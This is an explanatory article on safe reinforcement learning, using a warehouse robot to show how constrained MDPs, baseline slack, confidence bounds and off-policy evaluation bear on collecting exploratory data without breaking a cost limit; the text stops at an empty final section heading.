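# Collecting new data with a policy that is already safe

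## Why a safe policy needs new data, and why collecting it is risky

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. It learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the policy may do. An operator can easily end up with a policy that stays within the limit but does its job worse than it could. Finding a better one usually takes data on behaviour that the current policy never shows, and collecting those data means letting the system do things nobody has yet checked.

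One example is a warehouse robot that carries bins from the shelves to the packing stations. Each work shift is an episode that starts and ends at the robot's dock. The robot earns one unit of reward for each bin it delivers. Each knock against a shelf or a pallet adds to its cost, which records harm or risk at each step. The total cost of a shift is between 0 and 50 units. The operator accepts an average of at most 10 units per shift, and the robot's current policy averages 6.

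The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It consists of a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function and a cost function attach two separate numbers to every step. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

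where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of one episode under policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the safety limit, here 10. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing the limit, of which this cap on expected total cost is among the most popular. Because it caps an average, a single shift that costs 30 units does not breach it, while a policy whose shifts average 11 does.

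If an operator instead subtracted damage from bins and maximised the combined score, enough bins would outweigh any amount of damage. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), keeping the two separate stops a learner from earning high reward through harmful behaviour.

The robot's current policy is its baseline policy, which the operator knows to be safe at the start and can always fall back on. The slack, written $\kappa$, is the limit minus the baseline's expected cost. For the robot, $\kappa = 10 - 6 = 4$ units per shift.

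### What the robot's own logs leave out

Suppose the operator has records of 10,000 shifts. Offline reinforcement learning is a natural first approach. It trains a policy on a fixed dataset like this one without acting further in the world, so the training itself breaks nothing.

Two routes lead to the packing stations, one along the outer wall and the other through the loading bay, where pallets come and go. The engineers who wrote the baseline kept the robot out of the loading bay. Shifts on the outer route deliver 20 bins at an average cost of 6. Suppose that in one warehouse, shifts through the loading bay would deliver 30 bins at an average cost of 8, so the best safe policy would always go that way. In a second warehouse, they would deliver the same 30 bins at an average cost of 30, three times the limit. The 10,000 records look the same in both warehouses. A million more shifts under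 the same policy would give a more precise estimate of the outer route's cost, but wouldn't show whether the loading bay's cost is 8 or 30.

What the log lacks is coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a candidate policy would meet. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the condition in its simplest form. To judge a candidate $\pi$ from data that another policy $\pi_D$ produced, one can weight each recorded episode by how much likelier the candidate was to choose the same actions:

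$$\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as $\pi_D$ gives positive probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. If the baseline had picked the loading bay at random in 5% of shifts, a candidate that always picks it would have a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. About 500 of the 10,000 shifts would count toward its estimate, each with a weight of 20. The actual baseline never picks the loading bay, so the ratio is infinite.

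Longer chains of decisions make the problem worse. If the robot chose its route afresh three times per shift, the ratio would be $20^3 = 8{,}000$, and only one or two of the 10,000 shifts would show the loading bay chosen all three times. Other methods avoid this exponential growth by learning about individual states instead of whole episodes, but they still need data on the states and actions that the candidate would visit. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that where such data are wholly missing, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. An operator may well assume, for example, that a simulator of the loading bay is accurate or that the bay behaves like any other aisle, but the new policy is then only as trustworthy as that assumption.

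A cautious baseline is an especially poor source of such data. It avoids some actions because they are harmful and others because nobody knows whether they are, and much of the possible improvement lies among these unknown actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) argues that a learner can outperform the policy that produced a log only if the log contains exploratory actions which that policy would not have taken, including bad ones. Experiments in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) support this. Performance generally rose as the datasets covered more states, even though the broader datasets contained worse actions, and the paper advises practitioners to put coverage ahead of quality when they collect data. Worse actions there are those further from the best achievable performance, but in a loading bay they can also crush a pallet.

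If the learner trains on the limited log anyway, it has to guess the consequences of actions it has never seen, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the central danger of the offline approach. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that offline safe learning often produces policies that are either unsafe or overly cautious, which they attribute largely to the difficulty of judging one policy from another's data. When they ran policies that take a target cost as an input, the actual cost could be above the target or well below it, depending on the task and the trained model.

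Sooner or later, then, the robot has to drive through the loading bay.

### Harm that later reward does not repay

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the familiar way to handle missing data is to explore first (act to gain information) and exploit later (act on what is already known to earn reward). Researchers usually measure the balance between the two by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always running the best safe policy.

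Better performance later can offset early regret. Suppose the robot delivers 10 bins in each of its first 20 shifts in the loading bay, when the baseline would have delivered 20 per shift. It is then 200 bins behind. If it delivers 30 bins a shift from then on, it catches up with the baseline after 20 more shifts and then moves ahead. Better performance later can't undo damage, such as a pallet crushed in the first week.

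Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argue that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes, openly or not, that a learner can recover from any error. In the simplest problems, theorists do this by assuming that rewards are bounded. Where actions change the state, they usually also assume either that the state resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Liaw and Plaut instead study an agent whose losses have no bound. In each situation it either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a fixed policy whose reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. Suppose the reward for committing is $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ measures how far the situation lies from familiar ones and $L$ is a constant. An agent that commits on the first round whatever the situation then has an expected regret of at least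 $L$ times the average distance, minus 1. If very strange situations are common enough to make that average infinite, the agent's expected regret is infinite after one round, and no later success can offset it.

The robot's situation is less severe, because its damage stops at 50 units a shift and it returns to its dock. But the CMDP blocks the same trade in a different way, because its constraint does not depend on reward. A policy with an expected cost of 30 is unsafe whether it delivers 30 bins or 3,000.

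An operator might require only the final policy to meet the limit after training. Wendl and colleagues adopt the stricter requirement that $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ that runs in every episode $n$, including the first. Policies may perform poorly during training as long as they are safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the same challenge, which it calls the safe exploration problem, as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

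Most methods offer much less. Wachi, Shen and Sui list 18 online algorithms for a limit on expected total cost, and they credit only one, DOPE, with a safety guarantee during training. Five others have a guarantee only once training has converged, and the remaining twelve have neither. The list is a selection, and newer algorithms have appeared since, but an operator who picks a popular "safe" algorithm should not assume that it is safe while it is learning.

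How violations are counted also matters. Some analyses add up expected cost minus the limit over all episodes and require only that the total stay small. Ten baseline shifts then bring the robot's total to 40 units below zero, which is enough to offset one shift under a policy with an expected cost of 50. Applying the limit to each policy separately rules out that shift.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

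A learner that starts with no data and no assumptions cannot guarantee the stricter kind of safety. It has to run some policy in its first episode, and there is always a possible warehouse in which that policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Liaw and Plaut cite the simplest version of this difficulty, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action is unboundedly good, the other is unboundedly bad, and the agent can only guess which is which. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) explain in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner begins with a set of actions that is safe under every version of the constraint it still considers possible.

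In some problems, a learner that knows one safe policy can very probably avoid violations while it learns, even without full knowledge of the environment. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, holds that some violations are inevitable without such knowledge or perfect prior knowledge. But in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume only that the learner knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Their algorithm then keeps every policy it runs within the limit, with a probability the operator can set as close to 1 as desired. Earlier algorithms had bounds on both regret and total excess cost that grew roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, and the new algorithm's bound on regret still grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy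 exists, the guarantee is weaker: there may be violations, but the total excess cost stays below a fixed bound however long learning goes on. The proofs cover only problems with a small, finite number of states and actions, so they don't apply to a robot that steers by camera.

For the robot, that policy is the baseline. The learner can run it in the first episode and return to it whenever there isn't enough data to show that an alternative is safe. The baseline's expected cost is 4 units below the limit of 10, and no shift can cost more than 50. With this slack, the robot can try untested behaviour on a small, calculable share of its shifts and still keep its expected cost within the limit. Less slack means slower learning, at least in the theoretical guarantees. The leading term of the regret bound that Liu and colleagues prove is inversely proportional to the slack, so reducing the slack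 from 4 to 2 would double that term.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, consider it reasonable to assume that a baseline exists. Many engineering systems already run a solution that their operators have verified as safe, even if it performs poorly. Where there is none, a developer can imitate expert demonstrations, or train a policy only to reduce cost until the cost falls below the limit. Even a policy verified as safe may not be, since measurements like the robot's average of 6 are estimates from a finite number of shifts.

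A learner may know a safe action and still be unable to learn anything by repeating it. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, an action is a list of numbers $a$, the constraint is $f \cdot a \le 0$ for some unknown $f$, and the learner knows only that $a = 0$ is safe. Since $f \cdot 0$ is zero for every $f$, repeating this action never rules out any value of $f$, so the learner can never establish that another action is safe. The safe action also sits exactly on the limit, which leaves no margin for trying anything else. A robot parked on its dock would learn just as little about the loading bay, but with a cost of zero and a limit of 10, it would have some margin to leave the dock.

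Getting out of such a position takes expansion, which means gathering data to enlarge the set of policies the learner can show to be safe. The robot explores when it tries different speeds along the outer wall, even if it already knows they are all safe. It expands when it gathers evidence that would let a policy that goes through the loading bay pass the safety check. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting conflict, in which a learner needs data on all actions to plan well for whatever goal comes later, but the limit may rule out some of those actions during collection.

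The evidence is useful whichever warehouse the robot is in. If loading-bay shifts average 8 units, the robot can take the short cut every day. If they average 30, the short cut still has some use, because the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to Altman. If the robot takes the loading bay with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$ each shift, its expected cost is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 30 = 10$, exactly the limit, and it delivers between 21 and 22 bins a shift on average, compared with 20 for the baseline.

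## Setting the safety limit and measuring the room below it

The robot's slack of 4 units is the gap between the limit the operator chose and the average the operator measured. A limit in the wrong form may allow the harm the operator was worried about. The measured average can also be too low, since a policy with a true average of 11 units a shift can easily average 6 over its first few shifts.

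### Matching the limit to the harm

A limit on expected cost per episode suits harm that is frequent, small and repairable, such as scraped shelving. If the repair bill grows in proportion to the damage, the operator cares about the average. But an average ignores how the damage is spread over shifts. A policy that costs nothing in four shifts out of five and 50 units in the other averages 10 units per shift, which meets the robot's limit even though one shift in five ends in a serious accident.

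An operator who mainly fears accidents can limit the probability of failure instead. The operator defines failure, say as a shift that costs 40 units or more, and caps how often it may happen, say at 1% of shifts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) points out that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. The policy with an accident every fifth shift fails 20 times as often as this cap allows. A policy that costs 11 units in every shift never fails by this definition, but it breaks the limit on expected cost.

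A limit on expected cost also loosely limits how often failures happen. A policy that averages 10 units per shift can't reach 40 in more than a quarter of its shifts, because those shifts alone would push the average above 10. The survey by Wachi and colleagues describes a similar indirect limit for robots that must keep out of certain states. The probability of entering a forbidden state is never more than the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. This indirect limit can be much stricter than necessary. If the robot enters a forbidden zone in one shift out of 100 but stays there for 20 steps, the probability is 1%, while the expected number of steps is 0.2, which guarantees only that the probability is at most 20%.

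The right kind of limit depends on whether the timing of harm within an episode matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A cap on total energy use works well for the car, because it doesn't matter which kilometre used the energy. Timing does matter for speed near people, because driving slowly all morning doesn't make up for one fast pass beside a worker. The operator then needs a limit on every step, such as walking pace within two metres of a person, or on states, such as a ban on entering a marked walkway. The limit may also vary from step to step, as speed limits do along a road.

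An operator may also want to cap the actual total damage in every shift. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting the damage at each step, with a limit that shrinks as damage accumulates. If no shift may cause more than 10 units of damage and the robot has already caused 7, its next step may cause at most 3.

Limits that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward a policy can earn, but they have an advantage during data collection. Of the ten algorithms the survey lists for limits that must hold with certainty at every step, nine have a safety guarantee during training, compared with one of the 18 for limits on expected total cost.

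A fourth option is to cap the total cost of the collection campaign, for example at 1,000 units over 100 shifts. This suits harm that draws on a common pool, such as a repair budget or the life of a set of tyres. It would be a poor choice where good episodes don't undo the harm done in bad ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) describes two such cases. In a power grid, repeated overruns build up mechanical or thermal stress. In automated anaesthesia, even a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

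Finally, the operator can require the learner to earn at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), a small $\alpha$ means that the manager tolerates only small losses, which leaves the learner less freedom to explore. This limit protects revenue, but it does not protect against harm that the reward leaves out. For example, a robot that delivers 30 bins when the baseline delivers 20 meets the limit for any $\alpha$, even if it causes 30 units of damage.

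### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Suppose the robot runs its baseline for four shifts and then tries a new policy with an expected cost of 18.

| Shift | Expected cost | Mean so far | Cost minus limit | Total, with cancellation | Total, overruns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | −4 | −16 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 8.4 | +8 | −8 | 8 |

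The running mean never exceeds a limit of 10 and ends at 8.4. The five shifts also stay within a campaign cap of 50 units, with an expected total of 42. The fifth shift, however, exceeds the per-episode limit by 8 units. To check the other kinds of limit, the operator would also need to know what happened at each step, how often a shift ended in an accident, or how many bins the robot delivered.

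*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines constraint violation as the total with cancellation, or zero if that total is negative. By this definition, these five shifts contain no violation.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use the word regret for excess cost as well as for lost reward, and they distinguish a weak form from a strong one. For cost, over $K$ episodes, the two are

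$$\text{weak} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The five shifts have a weak regret of −8 and a strong regret of 8. A learner that alternates between expected costs of 6 and 14 has a weak regret of zero over any even number of episodes, although every second episode is unsafe.

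A cap on strong regret restricts how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount or more. If all overruns total 8 units, at most eight episodes can have been over the limit by 1 unit or more. The cap doesn't guarantee that every episode is safe, and it treats one overrun of 8 units the same as 80 overruns of a tenth of a unit.

Müller and colleagues showed the difference between the two measures in simulations on a small, randomly generated problem in which reward conflicted with the constraint. They tested primal-dual algorithms, a common type that raises a penalty on cost when the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under. The standard version kept swinging between safe and unsafe policies for the whole run. Its errors largely cancelled out in the weak measure, while its strong regret kept growing. Their own version adds terms that damp the swings, and it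 settled near an optimal safe policy. They had to tune its settings by hand because the settings from their theory would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

Their guarantee is also weak. It lets strong regret grow as $K^{0.93}$, so, ignoring constants, the average overrun it allows per episode falls only from about 0.52 at 10,000 episodes to 0.38 at a million. Zuo and colleagues have since proved that an algorithm can keep strong regret for cost constant, up to logarithmic factors, however long it runs. Their algorithm targets a cost below the limit, by a margin that starts large and shrinks as data accumulate.

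Averages can also mislead an operator who plans to keep only the last policy. The alternating learner averages exactly 10, but if training stops on an even episode, the robot will run a policy that has a cost of 14. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make this case for guarantees about the final policy. Such guarantees used to require far more data. For problems with few states, halving the permitted error multiplied the number of episodes in an earlier bound by about 16,000, and their analysis reduces that factor to 64.

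The limit on each episode doesn't specify whether to average the expected cost over a random choice of policy. Suppose that before every shift, a random draw picks the new policy one time in five. Before the draw, each shift has an expected cost of $0.8\cdot 6 + 0.2\cdot 18 = 8.4$ and meets the limit, but over a year the robot does as much damage on average as if the operator had scheduled the new policy for every fifth shift. This doesn't matter if the only damage is scraped shelves. But a worker in the loading bay during a shift with the new policy faces an expected cost of 18, whether the policy was drawn or scheduled. Where people are at risk, the operator may therefore want the limit to hold after the draw as well.

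### Banked budgets

Some methods deliberately let good episodes pay for bad ones. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The learner keeps an account, called the budget:

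$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0.$$

Here $\mu_{I_s}$ is the expected reward of the option chosen in round $s$, and $\mu_0$ is that of the default option. The constraint holds as long as $Z_t$ never drops below zero.

The robot's default is the baseline, which delivers 20 bins per shift. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner must average at least 18 bins per shift, so each baseline shift adds 2 bins to the budget. Before the robot has any data on a new route, the learner assumes the worst case, that the route will deliver zero bins. It therefore needs nine baseline shifts to save the 18 bins required to try the route on the tenth. If that shift goes well, the estimate for the new route rises and the next trial requires a smaller budget.

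Wu and colleagues compare this approach with a simpler one that builds up the entire reserve before exploring freely. The simpler method multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is at least 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Alternating between saving and exploring only adds a fixed term to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that some such addition is unavoidable.

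Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to problems where actions change the state. Their budget counts the expected reward of the policies that the learner actually chose. In episodic problems, this means adding up each policy's expected reward and comparing the total with the baseline's. A condition on the rewards actually received would be impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. Averaging over everything the learner might have done would also fail, because the learner sees only one history and cannot estimate that average from it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does impose the condition on received rewards, but in a bandit problem where the default option gives a known, constant reward.

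Changing states also make it harder to refill the budget. In a bandit problem, every use of the default adds the same amount. Garcelon and colleagues point out that a baseline may perform worse than usual when it takes over from an unfamiliar state, so running it may not restore the budget straight away. The robot mostly avoids this problem by returning to its dock after each shift. But if an exploratory shift leaves a pallet across the outer aisle, the next baseline shift won't deliver its usual 20 bins or keep its cost at 6.

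An operator could account for damage in the same way. Four baseline shifts would leave 16 units of allowance unused, and the fifth shift in the table would use 8 of them. This makes sense for a repair budget, but Müller and colleagues argue that an autonomous vehicle can't make up for crashing into a wall by driving overly safely in the next episode. From here on, the robot's limit of 10 applies to the expected cost of each episode separately, and unused allowance doesn't carry over.

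### Certifying the baseline

Since the baseline's average of 6 is only an estimate, the operator needs an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true expected cost probably doesn't exceed. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses for this purpose, needs only two conditions: the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution, and their costs lie between known values $a$ and $b$. If $m$ episodes have an average cost of $\bar C$, then

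$$U = \bar C + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

is at least as large as the true expected cost with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability refers to the procedure. An operator who used it many times with $\delta = 0.05$ would get a bound that was too low in at most 5% of cases.

The robot's costs lie between 0 and 50, and its average is 6. To find how many shifts bring the bound down to 8, set the second term equal to 2 and solve for $m$:

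$$m = \frac{50^2 \cdot \ln 20}{2\cdot 2^2} \approx 936.2.$$

After 937 shifts with an average of 6, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true expected cost is at most 8. The certified slack, meaning the part of the slack that the data support, is $10 - 8 = 2$ units instead of 4.

Because the margin shrinks with the square root of $m$, halving it takes four times as many shifts. The operator needs 235 shifts just to establish that the baseline is within the limit. Using all 10,000 shifts on record would lower the bound to about 6.6 and raise the certified slack to 3.4, provided they came from the same policy under the same conditions. If the robot received new software a year ago, only the shifts since then count.

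Extra baseline shifts increase the room for exploration without adding a new kind of risk. The early ones help most, since the first 937 are enough to certify 2 units of slack and the next 9,063 add only 1.4.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the worst possible spread of costs between 0 and 50. The same 2025 paper derives another bound from Student's t-test, which uses the spread in the sample. If the robot's costs had a standard deviation of 5, about 19 shifts would be enough for a bound of 8. But so few shifts may miss a rare accident. Suppose ordinary shifts average 6 units with that spread, but one shift in 20 costs 50. The true average is then 8.2. A sample of 19 shifts would include no accident 38% of the time, and the t-test would then typically put the upper bound at about 8, below the true average. An operator who chooses the tighter bound assumes that the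 sample already shows how bad a shift can get.

### Checking more than once

If an operator ran ten independent checks at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one mistaken bound could be as high as 40%. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error probability among the checks. Ten checks with an error probability of 0.5% each have a combined error probability of at most 5%, whether or not they are independent. For the robot, this replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 200$ in the formula, which raises the requirement from 937 shifts to about 1,656 per check. Running ten times as many checks therefore takes only 77% more data per check, although each new policy still needs its own shifts.

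Some operators want to check the data after every shift and stop as soon as the bound is low enough, so the number of checks isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues use intervals that hold in all rounds at once, because the error probability for each round shrinks quickly enough to keep the sum small. Scaled to the robot's costs, their simplest version needs about 9,500 shifts to reach a margin of 2. They also give a tighter version for practical use.

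This problem is larger for learning algorithms that update their policy many times. Mestres and colleagues prove that the policies in their method stay near the safe set with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$ after $K$ updates, where $\bar\delta$ is the error probability of each update. With Hoeffding's bound and a combined error probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, the robot would need about 3,095 shifts for each new policy, or more than three million in total, which is practical only in simulation.

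In the same analysis, more episodes reduce the sampling error but not any bias in the estimates. Popular training methods reduce noise but introduce some bias, so the operator also has to set the limit a little lower to allow for that bias. Mestres and colleagues moved policies trained in simulation onto a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that some assumptions behind their proofs did not hold in those experiments.

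### Failures that have never happened

A different bound applies when the safety limit is on the probability of failure. If the true probability is $p$, then $N$ independent episodes all finish without failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound $1-\delta^{1/N}$. At 95% confidence, this bound is about $3/N$, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 shifts without a crushed pallet, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of shifts will have one.

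That may be good enough for pallets. But the operator might want at most one worker injury per 100,000 shifts, and showing that would take about 300,000 shifts without one. Testing alone can't establish such a limit for a single robot, so the operator has to rely on physical measures such as a speed governor or a barrier.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with certifying trained policies, gives an example in which about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a policy against a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence. By the same kind of calculation, 77 episodes are needed if one fails and 105 if two fail. The number required grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. *CORE-RL* recommends starting with a small test and continuing only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but an operator who can issue the certificate at any of several stages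 has to divide the allowed error probability among them.

### Judging a policy from another policy's data

So far, the policy under test has produced its own data. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's expected cost from episodes that a different policy produced, so it could in principle show whether a candidate is safe before the candidate runs. The basic method is the weighted average from the previous section.

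In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 shifts go through the loading bay, and each has a weight of 20 for a candidate that always goes that way. If those shifts cost 8 units on average, the weighted estimate is also 8, as it should be. But a single weighted cost can be as high as $20 \cdot 50 = 1{,}000$, so Hoeffding's inequality over all 10,000 shifts gives an upper bound of about 20. Since the robot makes this choice only once per shift, the operator can average the 500 loading-bay shifts on their own, which reduces the bound to about 10.7. That is still too high to certify the candidate. Bringing the bound down to 10 would take 937 loading-bay shifts, or almost 19,000 shifts in total at a rate of 5%.

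With three such choices per shift, the largest weight is 8,000, and the margin on the weighted estimate grows to about 4,900 units. The loss in a shift can't exceed 50 units, so the bound is uninformative.

One common remedy is to cap the weights. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, do this to check a banked budget in problems with continuous states. They pool the episodes of all the policies run so far and subtract a margin for error from the capped estimate. If the resulting total is too low, the learner runs the baseline. The cap makes the estimate less noisy but biases it downward, which is the cautious direction for reward.

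For cost, underestimating is the dangerous error. Suppose the loading bay's true cost is 30 units a shift. If the analyst caps the weight of 20 at 5, the estimate drops to 7.5, well below the limit. The analyst can instead estimate how far each shift stays below the maximum, $50 - C$, where $C$ is the shift's cost, and subtract the result from 50. The same cap then gives an estimate of $50 - \tfrac{5}{20}\cdot 20 = 45$, which is far too high but errs on the safe side.

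Without coverage, the method can fail without warning. The current baseline never enters the loading bay, so every shift in its log has a weight of zero for a candidate that always does, and the weighted average cost is zero. For a candidate that takes the loading bay half the time, every logged shift has a weight of one half, and the estimate is 3 units, half the baseline's own cost. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0 for the first candidate and 0.5 for the second.

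Daoudi and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every candidate overlaps enough with the policies that have already run. Designers can satisfy this assumption by restricting the set of candidates. They can therefore use off-policy evaluation to check modest changes to a policy that already varies its behaviour, but not to certify the robot's first trip through the loading bay.

### How a certificate lapses

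The bound of 8 applies to one policy under one set of conditions, and adding exploration changes the policy. Suppose the robot makes 200 decisions in a shift, and an engineer has it choose at random with 1% probability at each one. About 87% of shifts then include at least one random choice, so they don't run exactly as certified. A random swerve may add no cost in an empty aisle but 50 units beside a stacked pallet. A low rate of random choices therefore doesn't guarantee a small increase in cost, and the operator has to allow for that increase separately.

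The slack also changes with conditions. An average of 6 could come from quiet shifts that average 5 and make up 80% of the year, and busy shifts that average 10 and make up the rest. The baseline would then have no slack in the busy season. An operator who collects exploratory data in December should measure the baseline on December shifts.

Fresh measurements take time, however. A robot that works three shifts a day needs more than ten months to complete 937 shifts, and the warehouse may change again before then. Twenty robots with the same policy would need about 16 days. But if they share aisles, one fallen pallet can raise the cost of several shifts at once, and the calculation no longer applies because it assumes the shifts are independent.

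More data can't correct a cost function that leaves out some harms. The robot's cost function counts knocks against shelves and pallets, but not blocking a fire exit, passing close behind a worker, or loosening a stack that falls over the next day. The baseline may cause little of this unmeasured harm because its engineers kept the robot out of places where it could happen. In the loading bay, where people and forklifts cross the robot's path, an exploratory policy could put people in serious danger while staying well below 10 units of recorded damage. Before the first exploratory shift, the operator should ask the people who work there what could go wrong, and either add those harms to the cost function or forbid the actions that could cause them.

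## Designing the first exploratory batch

Once the operator has certified 2 units of slack and ruled out actions that endanger people, the simplest plan is to choose one data-collection policy, run it for a set number of shifts, and analyse the results afterwards. A fixed policy needs only one safety calculation and keeps the statistics simple. A learner that changes its choices as results come in tends to drop an option after a run of bad luck, so that option's recorded average stays too low. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, give this bias as one reason for online platforms to collect data with a fixed policy. They also point out that updating a policy in near real time puts a heavy load on the platforms' computers.

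### Mixing whole shifts

Suppose a random draw before each shift decides what the robot will do. With probability $p$ it runs an exploratory policy for the whole shift, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Nobody knows what the exploratory policy costs, so the operator has to assume the maximum of 50. If the baseline's true cost is 6, the limit requires

$$(1-p)\cdot 6 + p\cdot 50 \le 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{4}{44} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

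With the certified bound of 8 instead of 6, the share falls to $2/42$, or one shift in 21. At three shifts a day, that is one exploratory shift a week.

Lowering the worst-case cost of an exploratory shift can allow more exploration than collecting further baseline data. If the operator used all 10,000 recorded shifts to certify a cost bound of 6.6, the robot could explore in about one shift in 13. If the bound stayed at 8 but a speed governor capped the cost of an exploratory shift at 20 units, the robot could explore in $2/12$ of shifts, or one in six.

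This calculation limits only the average loss. The week's one exploratory shift may still lose 50 units, and the operator has to be able to absorb that loss whenever it happens. An operator who wants the limit to hold after the draw as well needs some evidence about the exploratory policy itself.

The number of exploratory shifts also varies. The operator should expect ten in 210 shifts, give or take about three. Scheduling exactly ten removes that variation and gives staff time to clear the loading bay beforehand. But if the operator always picks quiet days, or always has the bay cleared, the data will cover only those conditions.

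A fixed batch keeps the same share of exploration even if the first exploratory shifts go well, whereas algorithms such as StepMix and SWEET adjust the mixture as evidence comes in.

### Random actions at single steps

The robot could instead follow its baseline throughout the shift, except that at $t$ of its decisions it chooses an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$. We can see how much this can add to the expected cost by introducing the randomness one decision at a time.

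In the first batch, the robot follows the baseline except at the first of these decisions, where it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. The total cost of a shift lies between 0 and 50, so the random action can change the expected cost by at most 50. Randomising this decision therefore changes the overall expected cost by at most $50\varepsilon$.

Now randomise the second decision too. The robot reaches it in the same way whether or not the second decision is random, so the expected cost again changes by at most $50\varepsilon$. After $t$ such changes,

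$$\big|J_c(\pi_\varepsilon)-J_c(\pi_0)\big| \le \varepsilon \cdot t\cdot 50,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $\pi_\varepsilon$ is the baseline with random actions added. The bound includes knock-on effects, because each change counts everything that may happen until the end of the shift.

With a slack of 2, $\varepsilon t$ can be at most 0.04. If the robot may randomise any of its 200 decisions, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.0002, or one random action in 25 shifts on average. If it randomises only at the four junctions where the routes divide, $\varepsilon$ can be 1% with the same average number of random actions. With a 1% chance at all 200 decisions, the bound would guarantee nothing, because it would be 100 units, twice the most that a shift can cost.

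In the worst case, a single random turn is as dangerous as a whole shift of exploration. To allow more random actions, engineers need to know something about how much harm one can do. Suppose they can show that after any single random action, the baseline recovers well enough to keep the increase in cost-to-go (the expected cost from that step to the end of the shift) to at most 5 units. The same derivation then holds with 5 in place of 50, and the robot can take ten times as many random actions, which is two random actions in every five shifts. The 5-unit limit has to hold in every situation the robot might reach, including those it reaches only because of an earlier random action.

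### Spreading exploration over the actions

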